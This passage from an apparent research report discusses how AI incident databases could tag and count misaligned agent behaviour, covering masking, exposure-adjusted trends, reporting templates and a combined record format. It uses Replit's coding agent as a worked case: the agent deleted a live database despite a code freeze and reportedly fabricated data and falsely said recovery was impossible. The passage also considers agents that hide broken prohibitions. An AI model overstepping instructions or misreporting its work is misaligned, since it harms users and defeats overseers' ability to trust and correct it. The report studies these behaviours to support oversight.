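The coding agents behaved the same throughout, but the deepfakes more than doubled one ratio and pushed the other far below the threshold. This effect is known as *masking*. If a database gave the accounting agent's false report and a fake video of a politician the same tag, the deepfakes could hide a real problem with agents. A narrower tag, such as "reported work it had not done", would avoid this.

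Drug safety databases had such a flood of reports in 2021. According to Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, COVID-19 vaccines accounted for 49.2% of that year's reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. Across the three databases they studied, 221 drugs passed the usual thresholds for headache when the vaccine reports were included, compared with 387 when they were removed. The US database was hardly affected, because the United States collects vaccine reports separately.

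Micallef, Dogné and colleagues (2023), in *An exploratory study of the impact of COVID-19 vaccine spontaneous reporting*, recalculated 52 signals in the European database without the vaccine reports, using a measure similar to the PRR. The vaccine reports had strengthened 35 signals and weakened 15. Five of the weakened signals had fallen below the threshold, and one signal had passed it only because of the vaccine reports.

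A database with a "deepfake" tag could remove the flood of deepfake reports and recalculate in seconds, but that may not be enough to correct the masking. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *A Conceptual Approach to the Masking Effect of Measures of Disproportionality*, found that the drug with the most reports of a side effect causes the strongest masking of it, so analysts know which reports to remove first. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined reports of bone death and used 34 drugs as controls. In a fair comparison, the controls' ratios should have been near 1, but their median was 0.16. Removing the reports on three groups of drugs that dominated the data raised the median only to 0.44.

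Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, concluded that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects events that people seldom report. Masking may matter more in AI databases, because they are small by medical standards and people seldom report misaligned behaviour. The European Medicines Agency recommends analysing subgroups separately, for instance by region or age, but adds that small databases may not benefit. If AIID divided its roughly 1,600 incidents by country and type of system, many groups would have too few cases to compare.

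### More misbehaviour, or more use?

Even an accurate tag with no masking can't show why a count has risen. The European Medicines Agency notes that reports can rise even when a drug has not become more dangerous, for example because its use grows rapidly after launch, unfounded fears get publicity, or reports are duplicated. All of these could also raise counts of AI incidents. If agents did three times as many tasks in the second year of the worked example, the doubling from 40 to 80 would mean that misaligned behaviour per task had fallen by a third.

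Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and *exposure*, the opportunity for harm, separately. They start with a precise question in four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. Then they estimate harm and exposure in two periods and compare how fast each grew:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
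| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A fifth result, "Unclassifiable", applies when the evidence can't establish both trends. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, followed by estimates that combine partial sources, and then by experts' judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or experts can't agree, the analyst should abstain. The analyst states the uncertainty of each estimate, and a simulation uses it to calculate a probability for each result.

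Recorded incidents of injury or property damage involving driverless cars in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The simulation gave "Mitigating" a probability of 91%.

Another case concerned chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. Matching entries rose from two to 12 in AIID and from eight to 77 in the OECD's monitor. Mengesha and colleagues used figures published by OpenAI and several assumptions to estimate that such conversations had risen only 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations in which people sought this support had tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response had fallen from about 60% to 33%. "Mitigating" was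 again the most likely result, but with a probability of only 59%.

A comparable question about misalignment could be "In how many coding tasks per month does an agent take an action the user has forbidden?" The nearest public figures come from the Loss of Control Observatory, whose monthly count of scheming-related incidents rose 4.9-fold in five months. Even if these incidents were a fair sample of broken prohibitions, the classification would depend on how much the number of tasks with a prohibition grew over the same period. The trend was escalating if that number grew less than 4.9-fold, because agents then broke prohibitions more often per task, and mitigating if it grew more.

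Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much people use agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the increase with the growth in posts about AI, but that growth doesn't measure agent use. Analysts could estimate use from surveys, downloads of coding tools and companies' sales figures. Until somebody does, the increase is best classified as "Unclassifiable", which at least identifies the missing figure that regulators should ask companies for.

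The choice of periods also matters, because the framework compares only two at a time. The Observatory's daily rate of incidents roughly halved between March and June 2026 but recovered by July, so comparing March with July would show no change.

Misaligned behaviour also fits poorly with the framework's assumption that reporting is biased in the same way in both periods, so that the bias cancels out when they are compared. Mengesha and colleagues found this assumption hard to rely on for deliberate attacks, since attackers don't announce themselves and failed attempts go unreported. They could not classify their cases on cyberattacks or deepfake scams. An agent that hides what it did poses a similar problem. If agents became better at hiding when they broke prohibitions, users would report fewer violations per task, and the framework could classify a worsening problem as "Mitigating".

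## How can one record hold harm, cause and tags together?

A database is most likely to show that agents are disobeying more often if its behaviour tags are applied accurately. But an insurer also needs to know what the disobedience cost, and an engineer needs to know why it happened. A record with fields for behaviour, harm and cause can serve everyone, provided someone fills them in. Designers of databases and reporting forms disagree about how much of such a record should be standardised.

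### One form or several schemes?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. Its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles for deciding which new ones to accept. Contributors should have relevant expertise. Their categories should be clear enough to settle disputes and few enough to manage, and they should describe incidents without blaming anyone involved. Other principles cover relevance, licensing and machine-readable formats. The policy also favours contributors who will keep applying their taxonomy to new incidents and, preferably, have already applied it to existing ones.

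A short list of behaviour tags would fit most of this policy. It wouldn't duplicate any taxonomy AIID now hosts, and a tag like "acted against an explicit instruction" is more neutral than "misaligned". The policy's preference for taxonomies that already cover the old incidents would be the hardest part to satisfy.

The OECD wants reports from different countries to be comparable. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue that countries should agree on a format before they set up reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be "costly and inefficient". They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including AIID and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 add information the ten leave out. Countries can make more of the criteria mandatory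 and decide for themselves how to respond to incidents.

Choosing recurring criteria makes it easier to compare new reports with existing records, but it also favours what databases already collect. Most databases lack a field for broken instructions, so that field could only be included as one of the 19.

Sidhu and colleagues take a position between these two, since they want common definitions but see value in having several taxonomies. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no consensus as of July 2025 on what counts as an AI incident.

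Their distinction suggests that databases should standardise which facts a report includes before they standardise categories. If every report gives the model's version and the instructions it received, people can later classify the event in as many ways as they like.

### Would misaligned behaviour show up on the forms?

The OECD's form has seven mandatory items: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. For the link, reporters choose one or more of six options, such as "direct cause", "human error" and "failure to act", or specify another. The accounting firm would probably choose "direct cause", which Perset and colleagues define as a malfunction or an erroneous output and illustrate with a self-driving car that misreads road signals and crashes. An agent that deletes a folder it was told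 to keep would be in the same group.

The firm could mention the prohibition in its short written answer to an optional question about whether the incident was linked to the AI model. The severity scale starts at "hazard", so someone could also report a deletion that a safeguard had blocked.

Dixon and Frase (2025) propose a template for mandatory reporting in *AI Incidents*. They drew on twelve databases and documents about AI, and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Companies would have to report near misses, including harm that someone or something intercepted. The template has seven severity factors, such as how long the harm lasted and whether it can be put right.

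Dixon and Frase separate technical factors, such as malfunctions and poisoned data, from other factors, such as weak governance and misuse, under "mechanism of harm". They do this partly to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm, but they mean people's intentions. The template has no field for what the system did, but it has one for safeguards and policies already in place, where the accounting firm could enter its prohibition. A reader would then know that the prohibition existed, but not that the agent had broken it.

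The template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues comes closest to recording misaligned behaviour. Reporters describe what the system did or failed to do, and are told to "avoid causal explanations". Suspected causes go in a separate section with nine tick boxes, where a misaligned agent and a weak one would probably both count as a "model issue". Reporters can file an initial report and add to it later under the same identifier, which suits incidents whose cause emerges slowly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form likewise leaves the definitive root cause to the final report.

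| Template | Where a broken instruction could appear | Can a blocked attempt be reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Perset and colleagues (OECD) | The description, or the written answer about the AI model | Yes, as a hazard |
| Dixon and Frase | The prohibition could appear under existing safeguards | Yes, as a near miss |
| Sidhu and colleagues | The description of observable behaviour | Unclear, because the harm types are mandatory and don't include "none" |

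So none of the three templates has a field that would let someone count cases of misaligned behaviour directly. Free text is still valuable because it can record behaviour that the template's designers didn't anticipate. Frase and Dixon argue in *AI Incident Collection* for gathering both structured and unstructured data, since AI systems may behave differently in conditions that nobody tested.

### A combined record

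A database could combine the best parts of these forms in a record with five parts:

1. **Narrative and sources.** The narrative includes any instruction or limit the system had received, and the database keeps the full text of the sources.
2. **Harm and severity.** Coders can choose several types of harm, or "none".
3. **Causes.** Coders can list several, and they mark each one as known, possible or excluded.
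4. **Behaviour tags.** Coders mark each tag as observed, alleged, absent or not assessed.
5. **Codebook version.** This shows which definitions the coder used, and when.

GMF uses "potential" to mean that a cause probably applies. "Possible" sets a lower bar, so coders would have to attach a passage from the sources that points to the cause. Otherwise, "possible" would cover every incident in which an agent did something unwanted. "Absent" needs support too, such as a log showing that the agent obeyed. "Not assessed" covers tags that nobody has checked and tags that the sources don't settle. Coders should note which applies, because they can fix the first problem by reading the sources, but the second needs better evidence.

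Filled in for the Replit deletion, the record might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Narrative | In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live company database while Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. Lemkin had reportedly imposed a code freeze. The agent also reportedly invented data and wrongly said that nobody could restore the database. |
| Sources | Five news reports in AIID, a statement by Replit's chief executive, and an account by Lemkin's company, SaaStr |
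| Harm | Economic or property; reputational |
| Severity | "Incident" on the OECD's scale; data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies |
| Known cause | The agent could delete live data while doing development work |
| Possible causes | The agent lost track of the freeze; it gave finishing the job priority over the freeze; it lacked information about backups |
| Excluded cause | A person deleted the data |
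| Observed behaviour | Deleted data |
| Alleged behaviour | Acted against an explicit instruction; fabricated data; made a false report |
| Absent behaviour | None established |
| Not assessed | Continued after a stop command (the sources don't settle this) |
| Codebook | Version 1.0, December 2026 |

The deletion counts as observed because Replit confirmed it. NDTV quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that an agent in development deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". His statement also supports the known cause and rules out deletion by a person.

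The claim that the agent broke instructions rests mainly on Lemkin's account, so it is only alleged. According to The Register, Lemkin said the agent had violated the freeze a second time. Lemkin also said it had been told eleven times in capital letters not to do something, apparently referring to a set of 4,000 fictional people it had created. Fortune reports that the agent admitted running unauthorised commands, but a language model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence. If Replit published the session log, an editor could change "alleged" to "observed" or "absent" without changing the rest of the record.

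Listing several causes also lets readers match each cause with the behaviour it may explain. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain its false claim that nobody could restore the data. Development and live data were not separated, which explains how the deletion could reach the live database. Neither cause explains why the agent changed anything during a freeze. A record with a single cause would probably list the missing separation, which Replit began to fix within days, and omit that question.

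The sources also differ on the harm. The OECD record describes the data loss as "permanent", but according to the AI Incident Database, the agent's false claim delayed recovery, which implies that at least some data was recovered. An editor should keep both accounts until someone confirms whether the loss was permanent.

#### Would it inflate the number of misalignment cases?

Someone could add the "known" and "possible" cases together and claim that misalignment is surging. The record can't prevent this, but the database can publish only separate totals for the two groups.

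An "excluded" label also helps, because it shows how often a suspected cause is ruled out. Suppose 100 records list misalignment as a possible cause, and investigators obtain logs for 20 of them, confirming misalignment in four and excluding it in 16. The database would list the other 80 as open, but readers would have some reason to think that most of them have another explanation. The 20 may not be representative, though, because companies may be more willing to share logs when they expect to be cleared.

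To find out whether disobedience is rising, people should count the behaviour tags instead.

#### Who would fill it in?

The most serious practical objection to recording all three is the work it takes, as AIID's partly applied taxonomies suggest. According to Perset and colleagues, CSET's scheme for AIID has 70 criteria, and GMF has 18.

The combined record is practical only if most of it is optional. The essential parts are the narrative, the sources and perhaps half a dozen behaviour tags. Software already assigns harm types, and coders can leave the causes blank until somebody investigates. If the tags took three to five minutes per incident, as existing GMF labels did, one person could code AIID's roughly 1,600 incidents in 80 to 133 hours, or two to three and a half weeks of full-time work. Doing so would meet AIID's preference for taxonomies that cover the existing records. Coding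 the OECD monitor's roughly 19,500 entries would take 975 to 1,625 hours, so its operators would have to rely on language models and check a sample.

#### Would companies report honestly?

If a company reports that its own agent disobeyed, an injured customer's lawyers may later obtain the report. The company may therefore discuss the incident only with its own lawyers and report only what the law requires.

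Behaviour tags reduce this risk a little, because a company can confirm what its agent did without conceding that the product was defective. But the tag "acted against an explicit instruction" could do more damage in court than a vague "malfunction", because it is so easy to check. Companies would have more reason to be candid if the authority kept their reports confidential and published only coded, anonymous records. NASA does something similar for pilots, and California exempts AI companies' reports from its public records law. However, outsiders can't verify the codes if the reports are confidential.

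The OECD's form also records whether the submitter works for the organisation that developed or provided the system. This should affect how much weight readers give each mark. For example, "absent" is weaker evidence when it comes from the developer than when it comes from an outside investigator with the logs.

### Coding old records again

Before 2026, few people classifying incidents would have thought to record whether AI agents had coordinated with each other. A database that keeps its narratives and sources can add a tag for this later and apply it to old records. Someone first writes a definition with examples. A language model then searches the old texts, assigns the tag and attaches the passage that supports it, and people check a sample of the results.

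*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) did this for a different question, what people did to repair the harm after an incident. The study developed a list of these actions by hand, then used GPT-4 Turbo to apply it to all 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC at the time. The model first extracted who had done what, then identified which categories were present and gave evidence. In a sample of 200 incidents, it matched human coders on 87% of the actions and 79% of the people or organisations responsible.

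If a behaviour is rare, the people checking the model would also need to know how many real cases it missed. New categories can be hard for people to apply too. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, which classified organisations' responses to incidents, two people agreed substantially overall, but their chance-corrected agreement on one subcategory was only 0.17.

The way a record is written also affects how well it can be classified. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* warns that its counts for general AI harms rest on weaker measurement than those for security flaws. The 342 AIAAIC incidents it uses for those harms are written like news stories.

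The search software built by Mengesha and colleagues would help in two ways. It reports partial matches, such as an incident with the right harm but the wrong kind of victim, and a large number of these suggests that the definition is too narrow. It also estimates how many events each record describes. For example, the 12 AIID records from 2025 that matched a question about chatbots and self-harm described an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases in total, because some records summarised many conversations.

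#### What happens to the trend?

Changing the codes can make figures from different years incomparable. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because categories need revision as AI changes.

Storing the codebook version with every code partly solves the problem of changing definitions. When a new version comes out, the database's maintainers can keep the old codes, recode the old records, and publish both series. If the number of incidents coded "false report" rises by 50% under both versions, the new definition didn't cause the rise. If it rises only under the new version, someone should read the records whose codes changed.

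Recoding can't recover unrecorded details, so the database should also show how many records from each year have no answer to the question. The OECD's warning about the cost of aligning reports afterwards therefore still applies to facts, even though language models have made changing labels much cheaper.

### Linking similar reports

Software can also compare the texts without using any codes. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 815 AIID incidents and 3,805 reports. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks the incidents by how closely they resemble a new report.

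The best model put the right incident among its top three for 98.2% of the test reports. With only the titles, the figure fell to 77.2%, and a traditional keyword method reached 58.4%. The drop is another reason to keep the full text. In a separate test that added training reports in chronological order, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 95.3%, with a dip along the way.

These results concern reports about the same event, which usually share names, places and products. Finding different events with the same behaviour is much harder. The accounting firm's missing folder and Replit's deleted database have few words in common beyond "agent" and "deleted", but they are similar because each agent did something it had been told not to do. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook causes and other factors that the text doesn't state. Every test report also had a matching incident,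 so the test doesn't show how well the software would recognise a new event.

Text linking is therefore most useful for preventing duplicates and suggesting records to a human editor. AIID's automatic matches for the Replit incident were poor, so people looking for other agents that disobeyed instructions would probably do better to search by behaviour tag.

### What machine-readable vocabularies add

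Different databases will probably keep using different words for the same behaviour. An *ontology* can connect these terms by defining each one and its relationships to the others in a form that software can read. For example, it could specify that "deleted data against an instruction" is one kind of "acted against an explicit instruction". A search for the broad term would then also find records with the narrow one, and editors wouldn't have to enter both. The ontology could also mark OpenAI's "acted without authorisation" as related but not identical, so that researchers could decide whether to include it.

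*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for documenting the risks of AI products. One part, AIRO, defines the general structure, including how an AI system's use relates to its risks. A second part, VAIR, supplies the specific terms, so people can add a term without redesigning the structure. The work spanned seven versions of the AI Act between 2021 and 2024, so the developers had to accommodate changes repeatedly.

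An incident database could use the same division, keeping the five parts of the record fixed while the list of behaviours grows. Few current schemes are ready for this. Golpayegani and colleagues found that most AI risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers, and that MIT's is a spreadsheet without formal definitions that software could interpret.

An ontology doesn't make coders more accurate, and connecting two terms can spread one database's mistakes to another. If the Agent Incident Registry's "Rogue Agents" were listed as a kind of "acted against an explicit instruction", every search for disobedience would also return agents that criminals had operated successfully. Someone who knows both databases has to check each connection, and check it again whenever either codebook changes.
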